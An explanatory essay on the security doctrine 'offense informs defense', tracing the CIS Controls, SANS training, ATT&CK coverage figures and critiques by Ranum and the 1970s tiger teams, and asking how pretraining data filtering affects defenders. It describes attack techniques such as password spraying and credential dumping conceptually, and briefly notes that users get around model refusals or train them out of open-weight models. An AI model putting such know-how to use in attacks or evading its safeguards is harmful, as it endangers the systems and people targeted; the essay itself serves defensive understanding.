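# "Offense Informs Defense" in Security Practice: The Principle, Its Critics and the Filtering of AI Training Data

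## What does "offense informs defense" mean, and where did it come from?

"Offense informs defense" is a doctrine in computer security that defenders should choose and rank their protective measures by what they know of real attacks. It took its present form in the United States around 2008, in a joint project of government and private security specialists. It underlies the CIS Controls, a ranked list of defensive measures that the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) maintains, and much of the teaching at the SANS Institute, a large American training organization for security staff. The doctrine is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers of language models have to decide how much writing about attacks to leave in their training data, and that decision depends partly on how much of that writing defenders need.

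### From a two-page letter to the CIS Controls

In the mid-2000s Tony Sager led a group at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, that searched for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or configuration that an attacker could use. The group was probably the largest of its kind in the US government, so it saw many flaws, some found by its own staff and others by attackers. Sager recalls in *What's in a Name* that the same problems kept turning up in every domain, even though the NSA had been publishing security guidance since June 2001 and other bodies were putting out tools, training and frameworks. Most people came away from this help "more overwhelmed than empowered", and the question Sager heard most often was "what do I do first?"

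Sager called a meeting to answer the question, on the understanding that nobody would try to solve all of security in one sitting. The group's answer became a two-page letter to some friends in government, with advice for people who did not know where to start. In Episode 338 of the podcast *Modern CTO*, he called it a "throwaway afternoon project" for friends at the Pentagon.

The letter grew into a volunteer project under the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In February 2009 the project published the Consensus Audit Guidelines, a list of twenty controls, which are protective measures that an organization can put in place and check. According to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity audit guidelines recommended* (2009), the team came from the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the NSA, the Government Accountability Office, the Energy Department's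 laboratories and SANS. They began the work because intruders had been found deep in the systems of defense contractors.

SANS then took over maintaining the list, and most people came to know it as the SANS Top 20. According to Sager's *A Community Attack Model*, the list moved to SANS in 2009, to a nonprofit called the Council on CyberSecurity in 2013, and to CIS in 2015. (Center for Internet Security's *The Ongoing Evolution of the CIS Critical Security Controls* dates the SANS Top 20 to 2008.) Sager moved with the list, serving as the council's director of programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former DHS Secretary Launches Council on Cybersecurity*, and later leading the work at CIS. The story of the letter therefore comes largely from Sager himself, though press reports and testimony document the project well from 2009 on.

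### What the slogan opposed

The phrase seems to be older than the list. CSIS's *Twenty Important Controls for Effective Cyber Defense and FISMA Compliance* words it as "offense must inform defense" and credits it to the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a set of twelve federal projects for protecting government networks. CSIS explained it to mean that knowledge of attacks that have actually compromised systems is the foundation for building effective defenses. Federal agencies at the time did not measure their security this way.

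The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required agencies to run security programs and report on them. In *Testimony of Alan Paller*, Paller (2010), the research director of SANS, told a House subcommittee that agencies were spending their security budgets on three-ring binders full of reports that were out of date on delivery. He complained that the law had produced "paper-warriors" who could neither apply a security setting to a machine nor find a programming flaw, and that federal contractors paid people who could write about security 50 to 80 percent more than people who did it. He blamed the people who wrote the rules, saying they did not know how attackers worked and so asked the wrong questions, mostly about problems that had mattered a decade earlier. He had made the same charge at the launch in 2009, where, according to Nextgov, he regretted that the government took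 its advice on defense from "people who had never understood the offense".

Paller's most concrete evidence was a small table showing that a November 2009 audit, which followed the government's standard audit manual, included none of the sample tests for four of the critical controls. One of these tests measures how long an agency takes to notice an unauthorized machine on its network. Another sends harmless imitation attack traffic to randomly chosen systems to see whether anything blocks it. Paller picked the example himself, and one audit proves little about a whole government, but it illustrates his point. Testers who start from an attack want to know whether the defense would stop it, which documents seldom show.

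In the official record, House Oversight Committee's *Federal Information Security* (2011), Vivek Kundra, then the federal chief information officer, put the State Department's spending on paperwork compliance at $133 million over six years. John Gilligan, who headed the guidelines project, testified that the White House budget office had told agencies to implement the entire federal catalog of more than 300 controls, which no agency of any size could do. He compared the effort to running on a treadmill, which is good exercise but a poor way to get anywhere. Gilligan's group instead aimed its twenty controls at attacks by relatively unsophisticated attackers, which the NSA estimated made up about 80 percent of all attacks.

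The State Department had already changed course by then. John Streufert, its chief information security officer, testified that his staff now scanned every computer on the network at least every 36 hours, compared the guidelines with the attacks the department was actually receiving, and sent senior managers monthly letter grades. Measured risk fell by about 90 percent in a year, but the department was scoring its own open weaknesses, so a lower score did not necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

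Gary Guissanie of the Defense Department disagreed at the same hearing, saying that FISMA had significant strengths and that faults in carrying it out did not justify a major reform. The security writer Richard Bejtlich had the opposite worry, that the new list changed too little. In *Consensus Audit Guidelines Are Still Controls* (2009), he welcomed a step away from FISMA and urged anyone who lacked these controls to adopt them. But he objected that an organization with the controls in place still does not know "the score of the game", that is, how it is faring against real intruders. This seems right, because a list that experts drew up by studying attacks can turn into a compliance checklist as easily as any other.

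### The wording, old and new

By 2013 the slogan no longer included the word "must". Version 4.1 of the list, SANS Institute's *Critical Controls for Effective Cyber Defense* (2013), gives "Offense informs defense" as one of two guiding principles, alongside "Prevention is ideal but detection is a must". The slogan is the first of five tenets in version 7.1, and Center for Internet Security's *About the CIS Critical Security Controls* adds a strict rule for choosing controls: "Include only those controls that can be shown to stop known real-world attacks."

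Version 8, from May 2021, kept the slogan in first place but loosened the rule. *CIS Critical Security Controls Version 8* commits the Center for Internet Security to selecting, dropping and ranking controls based on "data and on specific knowledge of attacker behavior". The older wording excluded any control that nobody could match to a known attack. The newer wording bases the choice on attack data but leaves more room for judgment about what the data imply.

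CIS released the current edition, version 8.1, in June 2024 and was still issuing papers keyed to it in November 2026. Center for Internet Security's *CIS Critical Security Controls Version 8.1* lists its design principles as context, coexistence and consistency, and the slogan is not among them. Its absence means little, because those principles governed a light revision and the introduction to the March 2025 text, Center for Internet Security's *CIS Critical Security Controls Version 8.1* (2025), still describes the project as finding the most common and important real attacks and translating that knowledge into action for defenders. The introduction also says that CIS is collecting ideas for a version 9.

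All these versions address the people who write the list. None of them requires anything of the office manager who follows it.

### The slogan in the classroom

SANS handed the list to CIS in 2015 but kept the slogan, which it applies in courses that require much more of the ordinary defender. *SEC504*, its flagship course for people who respond to break-ins, runs for six days and gives half its time to hands-on work, with 44 labs. Students scan networks, crack passwords and run Metasploit, a popular toolkit for delivering exploits, which are code or procedures that use a vulnerability to gain unauthorized access or control. After some of the attacks, the students search the logs for the traces they left. Joshua Wright, who wrote the course, argues that a responder who has used the attacker's tools will understand why an incident happened as well as what happened.

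A more advanced SANS course, *SEC565* by Darnell and Maes, trains the attacking side. Darnell and Maes say that penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system to show its weaknesses, are good at listing vulnerabilities but less good at improving the people who have to notice an intrusion and respond. They teach students to form a "red team" that imitates a particular adversary from the first email to the theft of data, so that the defenders, the "blue team", can learn from the experience. They see improving the blue team as the red team's main job, and the course flyer extends the slogan: "Offense informs defense and defense informs offense." The SANS Institute uses the same sentence to promote purple teaming, in which an organization emulates attacks to check and improve its own detection.

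These are advertisements. It is plausible that practicing attacks makes people better at defending, but that claim needs better evidence than the word of the people selling the training.

### Two claims in one slogan

The slogan combines two easily confused claims. One is that somebody must study attacks to rank defenses (the ranking claim), and the other is that every defender must understand attacks (the every-defender claim).

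Gilligan made the ranking claim at the launch of the guidelines. In Route Fifty's *Agreement reached on security controls for IT systems* (2009), he argues that anyone who knows that attacks are under way has "a responsibility to prioritize your security investments" to stop them. Sager also relied on the ranking claim in his letter, and more or less assumed that the every-defender claim was hopeless as a plan. The letter's readers wanted a starting point because they could not work one out for themselves. In later slides, Sager again assumed that most enterprises cannot analyze attacks on their own, or cannot do it more than once. The 2025 text from the Center for Internet Security presents the shared list as a way to benefit from "the work of people they cannot hire or even meet". Enterprises can follow such a list without analyzing attacks themselves, provided that someone who understands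 attacks wrote it.

SEC504 depends on the every-defender claim, at least for incident responders. Paller moved between that claim and the ranking claim. He made the ranking claim when he complained that people ignorant of attacks had set the priorities in federal guidance. His complaint that the paper-warriors had no deep understanding of current threats was a call for everyone who calls themselves a security professional to have that understanding.

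The distinction matters because evidence for one claim may leave the other untouched. Suppose that most intruders get in through a few neglected basics. That would be a fine argument for a short ranked list, and it would tell us almost nothing about whether the person who applies the list should know how to crack a password. One can accept the list and skip the course. (One can also reject both, as the firewall designer Marcus Ranum does, on the ground that sound design is worth more than the study of attacks.)

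The doctrine is also compatible with hygiene, the routine protective work that every organization can do: keeping inventories, patching (installing the repairs that software makers issue), secure configuration, strong login and backups. The twenty controls of 2009 already included inventories, secure configurations, limits on administrators' privileges and data recovery. CIS now calls a subset of its list, Implementation Group 1 (IG1), the hygiene that every organization needs. SANS Institute's *CIS Controls v8* (2021) counts 56 measures in it. CIS used to call IG1 "basic" hygiene but switched to "essential" because, Sager explains, some people took "basic" to mean "easy". People who had studied attackers drew up this hygiene list, which forms the base of the doctrine's best-known product, for people who hadn't done that work.

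### Three levels of attack knowledge

People who need to understand attacks may need very little detail or a great deal. "Knowledge of attacks" can mean anything from a percentage in an annual report to a working piece of malware. Password spraying, a simple form of password guessing, can illustrate three levels of this knowledge. The vulnerability here is a login page that accepts weak passwords and asks for no further proof of identity.

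Attack statistics, the least detailed level, show which kinds of attack happen, how often and to whom. For password spraying, this would be the share of last year's break-ins that began with a guessed password, perhaps broken down by industry. A hospital manager who sees a high figure has a reason to pay for a second login step, such as a code from a phone, even without knowing how spraying works.

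Technique descriptions cover what attackers do at each step, without working code. In password spraying, for example, an attacker tries one common password against thousands of accounts, waits, and then tries another. Locking accounts after five wrong guesses does not help much, because no single account collects enough failures to trigger the lockout. A defender who knows this can set an alarm for when many accounts each show one or two failed logins within a short time. ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques seen in real intrusions and maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, mostly describes techniques at this level of detail.

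The most detailed level is exploit detail: working exploits, malware code and step-by-step instructions. Here it would be the script itself, with its list of passwords, its timing and its settings for a particular login service. A tester wants such a script to check whether the alarm goes off, but an attacker can use the same script right away. SANS Institute students work at both of the more detailed levels in SEC504, which introduces ATT&CK and has them spray passwords with a ready-made tool and detect a spray in Windows records.

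The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. A competent programmer could turn the description of spraying above into a script in an hour or so. With a subtle flaw in an operating system, the same step might take an expert weeks, so the missing exploit detail is a real obstacle.

Language models learn from text that mixes all three levels. A developer trains a model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right fragment more likely. After many repetitions, the model can reproduce and combine much of what the writing contained, including breach reports and published exploits. Developers can then train the model to decline dangerous requests, but the knowledge remains in the model, and users find ways around the refusals.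 If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, users can remove the refusals entirely through further training. Some developers have therefore considered pretraining data filtering, which means removing chosen text before the model first learns from it. A filter that caught every page about password spraying would remove the hospital manager's percentage along with the attacker's script. If the filter caught only the script, the model could still answer the manager's question, but the tester would be the defender most likely to miss the script.

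## How does attack knowledge become a list of defenses?

The people who maintain the CIS Controls have changed their method several times since Sager's two-page letter. They began by pooling what trusted colleagues remembered, later sorted attacks into stages, and now count how many known attack techniques their defensive measures address. Outsiders can check the newer methods more easily, but the resulting numbers are easy to misread.

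### Trusted colleagues and their stories

On a 2016 slide, Sager described the original method as "Gather a few friends that I trust". He then added thousands more friends and repeated the exercise. The friends drew up an informal list of attacks they had dealt with themselves and checked each proposed control against it. Curtis Dukes, who runs the best-practices work at CIS and also came from the NSA, told Erlin, an interviewer for the security company Tripwire, that each person "brought their stories of cyber threats".

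This method lets experts use what they know without publishing it, which matters when some of them come from an intelligence agency. But outsiders can't check the result, and the experts probably remember unusual attacks better than routine ones.

So the volunteers began to tie the list to published attack statistics. Every year the telecommunications company Verizon issues its *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a statistical study of break-ins. According to CIS (2016), after Verizon's analysts finished their work for the 2013, 2014 and 2015 reports, a volunteer team matched each year's most important categories of attack to individual measures in the Controls. Verizon included the resulting map in its own recommendations.

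### A grid of stages and functions

In November 2016 CIS published the Community Attack Model, a grid that shows what a defender can do at each point in an attack. Its nine columns are the stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance and the preparation of tools, through delivery (getting a malicious email or file to the target) and the first compromise, to the attacker's objective, such as stealing data. Its five rows are the functions identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, which CIS took from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework. Each cell lists the controls that perform one function at one stage.

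The idea of stages came from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, whose analysts described intrusions as a "kill chain". Lockheed took its rows from military doctrine (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), and CIS replaced them with functions that civilian organizations already knew. A security manager can use the grid to look up ways to detect an attacker moving between machines, or fill in a second copy with the tools the organization already owns. If nearly all of those tools sit in the early columns of the "protect" row, the organization has spent its money on keeping attackers out and has little to use against those who get in. Limits on administrators' privileges appear at three stages in that row, so one measure can obstruct an attacker more than once.

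According to a note on the grid, the "identify" function was hard to define because it has more to do with the organization than with any attacker. The controls in that row include the inventories of hardware and software, which were first and second on the list at the time. Inventories are useful because nobody can patch a machine they have forgotten about. But their link to any particular attack is indirect, so they fit awkwardly with the strict rule that every control must demonstrably stop known attacks.

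CIS planned to keep the grid current by asking analysts on a conference call whether they had seen attacks that did not fit it. The grid was still qualitative, so a manager could see from a full cell that options existed but not how well they worked.

### Counting techniques

In 2020, CIS tried to quantify how well the Controls protect organizations with the Community Defense Model. It wanted to know how strong a defense IG1, the hygiene subset, provides on its own, and how to choose further safeguards (CIS's term for individual measures) from the two larger groups. Those groups are meant for organizations that have more to protect or face more capable attackers.

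The counting depends on MITRE's ATT&CK catalog, which gives attacker behavior a common vocabulary. Two companies may describe the same trick in different words, and their reports can't be added together until the trick has one name. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's goal at each point, a technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific variant. Password spraying, for example, is a sub-technique of "brute force", which belongs to the tactic of obtaining credentials. The catalog also lists mitigations, which are broad defensive ideas such as requiring a second login step.

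To build the first version, CIS (2020) took the five most important types of attack from Verizon's report and other sources: web application hacking, insider misuse, malware, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment) and targeted intrusions. It wrote out each type as an "attack pattern", a set of ATT&CK techniques. It then matched the mitigations that ATT&CK lists for each technique to safeguards, and counted the techniques that had at least one matching safeguard.

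Matching attacks to defenses takes the most judgment. *Mapping Methodology*, a guide from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center at MITRE, describes this kind of matching for a federal catalog of controls. Its example is credential dumping, in which an intruder copies passwords, or scrambled versions of them, out of an operating system. In one variant, the intruder reads them from the memory of LSASS, a Windows process that handles logins. The analyst reads ATT&CK's entry on the relevant mitigation, then the entries on the technique and its variant, then the candidate controls, and keeps the controls that fit. For credential dumping, these are access restrictions, standard configurations, vulnerability scanning and system monitoring. The center's *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (2026) applies the same method to controls for cloud services.

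The main result of the first version, according to CIS (2020), was that the full Controls mitigate about 83 percent of all ATT&CK techniques. In CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model*, Dukes put the figure for IG1 alone at about 62 percent, with a focus on the earlier stages of an attack. For the second version, released in September 2021, CIS (2021) gave an IG1 figure for each type of attack. The table compares the two versions. A dash means that CIS's announcements did not include the figure.

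| Techniques counted | Version 1, IG1 | Version 1, full Controls | Version 2, IG1 | Version 2, full Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in ATT&CK | about 62% | about 83% | 74% | 86% |
| All five attack types together | – | – | 77% | 91% |
| Malware | 79% | – | 77% | – |
| Ransomware | – | 90% | 78% | 92% |
| Web application hacking | – | 100% | 86% | – |
| Insider misuse | 100% | 100% | 86% | – |
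| Targeted intrusions | – | 80% | 83% | – |

The two halves of the table have different denominators. CIS explained before the second release that version 1 counted techniques in ATT&CK 6.3, while version 2 counted both techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK 8.2. Version 2 was also stricter, because it credited a safeguard only with the specific techniques it could mitigate or detect, not with every technique listed under a mitigation. The Controls had also changed, with IG1 growing from 43 safeguards in the first version to 56 of 153 in the second.

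The finer counting explains some odd changes in the scores. It is the most likely reason that IG1's score against insider misuse fell from 100 to 86 percent even though IG1 had gained thirteen safeguards. An organization that had followed IG1 all along was no worse protected than before.

### Why coverage is not the share of attacks stopped

CIS says that IG1 "defends against" 78 percent of ransomware techniques. That figure counts techniques and doesn't measure the share of ransomware attacks that fail, though a hurried reader could easily take it that way.

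A match between a safeguard and a technique is a yes-or-no judgment. Under the MITRE center's guide, a match means that the safeguard "may prevent" the technique from succeeding. The guide defines no degrees of effectiveness, so a safeguard that works nine times in ten counts the same as one that works one time in ten.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attack needs five steps: delivering an email, running a program, stealing a password, reaching a server and encrypting its files. The attacker has one technique for each step, and each time a safeguard blocks it with a probability of 0.3, independently of the other steps. The attacker has to get through all five, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17. So about 83 percent of attacks fail, even though each safeguard lets the attacker through more than two times in three. (That this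 matches the 83 percent in the table is a coincidence.)

Suppose the attacker instead has three alternative techniques at every step, each blocked with the same probability of 0.3. The defender stops the attacker at a step only if all three safeguards work, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. The attacker therefore gets past each step with a probability of 0.973 and past all five with a probability of about 0.87, so only about 13 percent of attacks fail. By CIS's count, coverage is 100 percent in both cases, because every technique has a safeguard that may prevent it.

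The last two rows of this table assume safeguards that never fail. The measure is still flawed in those cases, because it matters where the defender puts the safeguards.

| Invented defense | Techniques covered | Attacks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One technique per step, each blocked with probability 0.3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | about 83% |
| Three techniques per step, each blocked with probability 0.3 | 15 of 15 (100%) | about 13% |
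| Three techniques per step, two of them always blocked at every step | 10 of 15 (67%) | 0% |
| Three techniques at every step, all three always blocked at one step only | 3 of 15 (20%) | 100% |

The example depends on two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that safeguards work or fail independently. A neglected computer tends to lack several protections at once, and in the extreme case where either all the safeguards work or none do, 30 percent of attacks fail whether the attacker has one technique per step or three. The second is that the attacker can keep trying. If the first blocked attempt always alerted someone who then removed the intruder, the alternative techniques would be useless and the failure rate would return to 83 percent. This is a good reason to fill the "detect" row of the 2016 grid as well as the "protect" row.

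A criminal who runs one script against thousands of companies and moves on when it fails resembles the attacker with a single technique per step, while a patient intruder who wants one particular company's files is more like the attacker with three. ATT&CK lists many techniques for most tactics, so the patient intruder usually has another one to try.

CIS's figures hint at the problem with treating coverage as a success rate. In version 2, IG1 covers 83 percent of the techniques in targeted intrusions but only 77 percent of those in malware attacks. If these were success rates, the cheapest safeguards would work better against determined intruders than against ordinary malware. CIS plainly doesn't believe that, since it tells organizations that face more sophisticated attacks to go beyond IG1.

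The count also gives every technique the same weight, although attackers use some far more than others. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* covers about 1.6 million sightings of techniques between August 2021 and September 2023. Fifteen techniques made up 82 percent of those sightings. The core catalog had 201 techniques, so a defender could cover the other 186, score 93 percent, and remain open to most of what attackers were seen doing.

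Weighting techniques by how often attackers use them would help, but the frequency data are unreliable. The abuse of scheduled tasks, which ranked first in the center's previous report, didn't make the top fifteen in this one. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) compared 22 public sources of such statistics and found that 36 percent of techniques and 85 percent of sub-techniques appeared in none of them, though only 13 of the sources reported sub-techniques. Each type of source also had a different top ten. For instance, only incident responders reported infections that began with a visit to a compromised website, probably because tracing an infection back that far requires an investigation. A technique missing from the statistics may be rare, or the people who collected them may have had no way to see it.

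The percentages are also dated. Tripwire pointed out that the mapping for version 8 of the Controls still relies on ATT&CK 8.2. Cyentia counted 193 techniques and 401 sub-techniques in version 12.1. By November 2026, the catalog had reached version 20, and Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* listed 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The 2021 figures don't show how well the Controls cover the additions.

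CIS staff presented version 3.0 of their model in a June 2026 webinar, *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), and scheduled it for release that year. The main addition is information about when in an attack a safeguard acts, which bears directly on the weakness in the example above. A defender could use it to see that all the safeguards act in only two of the five steps, or that one step has no gaps, which a single percentage doesn't show, but couldn't tell from timing alone how often a safeguard works.

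In Government Technology's *CIS Releases New Data Road Maps to Guide Cyber Upgrades*, Dukes called version 2 "not a magic bullet or a perfect system". The coverage figures are useful for finding techniques that no safeguard addresses. Measuring how many break-ins the safeguards prevent requires comparing what happened to organizations that adopted them with what happened to those that didn't.

### A hygiene list, sorted by cost and checked against attacks

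The main product of this work is IG1, a hygiene list of ordinary measures. When Government Technology asked for basic steps that obstruct common ransomware methods, Dukes named secure configuration, patching, monitoring and limits on administrators' access. Safeguard 4.1, which requires an organization to establish and maintain a process for configuring its systems securely, was the most effective against the five attack types of all the safeguards CIS analyzed. A careful system administrator might have recommended secure configuration without the decades of attack research behind the list.

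According to CIS, the community sorted safeguards into the three groups by how difficult and costly they were to put in place. The Community Defense Model came later, and CIS used it to check whether the cheap and easy group covered the common attacks. Dukes told Erlin that the model was "backing up our choices" with data. The sorting by cost seems to have rested on informal judgment, since Dukes described working out what the safeguards actually cost an organization as a future goal.

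The model was a rather weak check on IG1. A safeguard only has to be one that may prevent a technique to count as a match, so any broad set of sensible measures would probably score well. A harder test would compare IG1 with a different set of 56 safeguards from the same list, at about the same cost, to see whether the attack data favor IG1.

Some of IG1 is also not covered by the check. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, written from CIS's point of view, concedes that some foundational safeguards, such as keeping track of equipment and software, may not appear in ATT&CK as defensive measures. The argument for keeping them is that other safeguards depend on them. The "identify" row presented the same difficulty, and CIS resolved it here in the same way, by relying on an understanding of how organizations work. That seems the right decision, but it means that attack data alone did not produce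 the list.

Attack data probably influenced the order of the measures and people's confidence in them more than the choice of measures. Experts who knew attacks well drew up the original list, so their knowledge went into it before anyone counted attacks. But by 2020 Dukes was describing IG1 as the safeguards that "show up on any to-do list for cybersecurity". If so, people who had never studied an intrusion could have written much of it. They would have had more trouble deciding what to leave until later, and attack patterns help with that decision. In CIS's *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense*, written for small and medium-sized businesses, a working group used the model's analysis to pick 40 IG1 safeguards for their value against ransomware.

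### How much exploit detail went into it?

CIS built the list mostly from attack statistics and technique descriptions. Its 2016 grid was meant to summarize attacks "by class or type" and explicitly not to capture complex or highly targeted actions. CIS also doubted the value of collecting ever more information about attackers, and argued that defenders' real problem was acting on what they already had. The later model uses threat reports to choose the attack types and ATT&CK entries to describe them.

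The credential-dumping example shows how much an analyst can do with knowledge at the middle level. An analyst who knew only that password theft is common could not choose between the candidate controls. Knowing that the passwords sit in the memory of a particular Windows process helps, because it points toward controls on access and configuration. The four steps of the MITRE center's method consist of reading, comparing and deciding, so the analyst never has to run a password-dumping tool or see its code.

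However, some of the statistics and descriptions come from people who work closely with attacks. Cyentia's researchers found that incident responders and companies that manage security for others reported two to three times as many techniques as other kinds of sources. They explained that such firms often have to reconstruct an entire attack. That work can involve taking apart the attacker's malware, which is exploit detail. The experts behind the Controls had similar backgrounds. Sager's group at the NSA hunted for vulnerabilities, Dukes had earlier led the agency's Systems and Network Attack Center, and CIS named "vulnerability finders" among the people it gathered to write the Controls. Their judgment about which defenses matter presumably owes something to years of close contact with working attacks, even if they examined no exploits while writing the Controls.

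So the claim holds for the people who assemble the list, but not for everyone whose work they depend on. A fairly small number of specialists handle exploits and malware and describe what they learn in more general terms. A larger group turns those descriptions into ranked safeguards, and a far larger one applies the safeguards.

Working without exploits makes the coverage figures less precise, however. The yes-or-no matches are crude partly because nobody has to test them. To replace "may prevent" with a number like the 0.3 in the invented example, somebody would have to run a working exploit against the safeguard many times and record how often it got through.

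## Why do some security experts reject the principle?

The CIS Controls start from attacks and work back to defenses. Before they existed, Marcus Ranum, an early firewall designer, argued in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) that this is the wrong place to start. The essay defines a "dumb idea" as an attempt, often a sincere one, to do the impossible. It criticizes antivirus software, penetration testing and hacking classes, and never mentions the slogan "offense informs defense". But three of its arguments apply to any defense that begins with the study of attacks.

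### Listing the bad or listing the good

Ranum reasons that nobody can finish a list of bad programs. In the early days of the internet, he recalls, there were perhaps fifteen well-known ways to break into a network, and an administrator could block each one. Harmful programs began to outnumber harmless ones around 1992. By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Almost anybody can list the good programs, however, and Ranum had only about 30 on his own computer. Under a policy he calls "default deny", a computer runs only the programs on the good list, so it refuses nearly all viruses, including those that nobody has written yet.

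Ranum had himself tried listing what is normal and treating everything else as suspect. When a client with a banking website wanted to divert known attacks to a dead end, he persuaded the client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of properly formed web addresses. He also used the approach on the logs of a firewall he wrote in 1994. His first program searched them for signs of trouble. His second version discarded the entries he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest, which included faults he would never have thought to look for. The firewall is his best example because he could notice an attack without knowing beforehand what it looked like.

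The objections are mostly about whether the owner of a real system can write the good list. In September 2005, subscribers to Dailydave, a security mailing list run by the exploit developer Dave Aitel, argued over the essay for weeks. Dinis Cruz (2005), a security consultant, agreed with default deny but pointed out that the owners of most fairly complex systems don't know what valid traffic looks like. Kyle Quest (2005) described what happens when such a company tries a product that allows only listed traffic. Its staff configure it as well as they can, but many things break when they turn it on, and they give up after several more attempts. The developers who knew the details may have left long ago. Daniel Miessler, in *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*, added that administrators look after systems that other people wrote and barely have the power to get patches installed.

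In the essay, Ranum had already asked how anyone could be a chief technology officer without knowing what the company's technology was doing. He told Quest that he had never claimed the good list would solve everything, only that it was a better idea than the bad list, and asked whether his advice was worthless because it did not fix past mistakes. His answer is fair, but it gives the owners of poorly understood systems no immediate steps to take.

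Comparing 75,000 with 30 also exaggerates the difference in work. An antivirus company writes one list and sells it to millions of customers, while each organization has to write its own list of good programs and revise it whenever someone needs a new one. Besides, Ranum was counting individual pieces of malware, whereas ATT&CK lists techniques, which multiply far more slowly. A list of bad things can stay short if its entries are general enough. So his argument is strong against products that recognize one known attack at a time, but much weaker against a ranked list of defenses that experts based on techniques.

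Default deny also has a gap that Ranum half acknowledges. He says it solves the problem of exploits that run installed programs the owner does not regularly use, which leaves out exploits for programs the owner does use, such as a browser that is open all day. Cruz also described a case in which listing something bad is plainly sensible. The developers know about a flaw but need two more weeks to patch thousands of machines, and the attack looks like no normal traffic. A filter for that pattern would take hours or days to deploy.

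The CIS Controls already include some of what Ranum wanted. Their inventories of hardware and software list what belongs on a network. These were the controls that CIS found hard to match to any attack, though in Ranum's view they don't need to match one.

### Attacking and repairing

"Penetrate and patch" is the practice of attacking a system from outside, fixing the flaw that turns up and then looking for another. Ranum wrote it out as a mock computer program in which the owner eventually gets hacked anyway. He argues that a repair nearly always adds new code and leaves the old design in place, so trial and error may toughen a bad system without improving its design. If the method worked, he argues, Internet Explorer would have run out of security flaws, but people had been finding two or three a month for ten years. The mail programs Postfix and Qmail had very few, because their developers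 had divided them into compartments with separate permissions.

By the same reasoning, he argues that penetration tests are pointless. If the network is badly designed, the testers will find endless holes, and if it is well designed, they will find nothing comprehensible.

The security company Errata Security replied at length in *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008). It objected that Internet Explorer had kept changing over ten years. For the flaws to run out, the industry would have had to stop writing new software and spend the decade auditing products like Windows 98. A hypothetical example shows why this objection succeeds. Suppose a browser starts with 300 flaws, its maker adds 30 a year along with new features, and testers find and remove 30 a year. After ten years, reports still arrive at the same rate, as Ranum observed, but the browser has 300 flaws instead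 of the 600 it would have had without the testers.

The dilemma is weaker still, because it assumes that owners know which kind of network they have. Nate McFeters (2005) conceded on Dailydave that penetrate and patch does nothing about future flaws, but he valued a test as a marker of where a company stands. Errata Security went further and said that a good test should change policy. If a tester guesses a password, the company should strengthen its rules for all passwords and keep checking them, and if a tester exploits a memory error on a server, it should configure its servers so that such errors do less harm. The reply compares Ranum to a unicycle seller who tells a beginner not to fall off and refuses to recommend a coach, since most people cannot do a thing right the first time if nobody has shown them what wrong looks like. It also mentions that Ranum's employer, Tenable, sold penetrate-and-patch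 tools. (Errata Security sold penetration tests.)

Miessler accepted Ranum's point about design but denied that it helps anyone who has to keep today's systems running. He thought it would be absurd to stop patching, and compared Ranum's complaint to criticizing the local police because nobody would need them if everyone were nice. The blog Financial Cryptography argued that flawed systems keep coming for an economic reason. A new company cannot pay for proper security until it has revenue, and it has little to protect until its business works. When Quest made a similar point about cost, Ranum answered that Qmail and OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay attention to secure design, were free. Developing them still took labor, even though users paid nothing.

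The only part of Ranum's argument that holds up is the premise that repairs do not turn a bad design into a good one. The people who first argued this had better evidence than the history of one browser.

### The tiger teams

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share a single computer, which would have to keep users with no clearance out of secret files. To find out whether existing machines could do this, the military formed "tiger teams", which logged in as ordinary users and tried to get at information they had no right to see.

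Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who took part in some of these attempts, described them in *Computer Security* (1979). His team found serious weaknesses within hours or days every time. On one IBM machine that held confidential procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. On a General Electric system at the Pentagon, the team could print a copy of the passwords the machine had left in its memory. Another organization put substantial effort into fixing essentially the same system, and the team easily got around the fixes.

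Multics, made by Honeywell, was the best-designed system Schell encountered. It checked whether a user's request was legitimate before carrying it out, but a user could change the request between the two steps. The team used its access to plant a "trap door", a secret way past the security checks, in the manufacturer's master copy. The trap door was fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000, and Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. Honeywell then built a new version that corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, but the corrections introduced another flaw, which the team used to break into the new version.

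James Anderson had already drawn the general conclusion in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report he wrote for Schell with a panel of experts. A tiger team's results depend on who is on the team, and repairing what it finds does not ensure that nothing else is wrong. If the team fails to get in, the system's security remains unknown. No tiger team that Anderson knew of had failed. He thought there was little chance of securing a system later if its makers had not designed it to be secure from the beginning.

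Schell also argued that new attackers tend to find new holes, even after earlier teams have found all they could. In his view, holes come from human oversight in a difficult design problem, so the repairs are likely to have holes too. An enemy needs only one hole that the designer missed, and Schell wrote that testing every possible program to find them all would take until the sun burned out. He worried most that a team would one day fail to break in and the owner would take the failure as proof of safety. He also wrote of a "penetrate and patch treadmill", 26 years before Ranum's essay.

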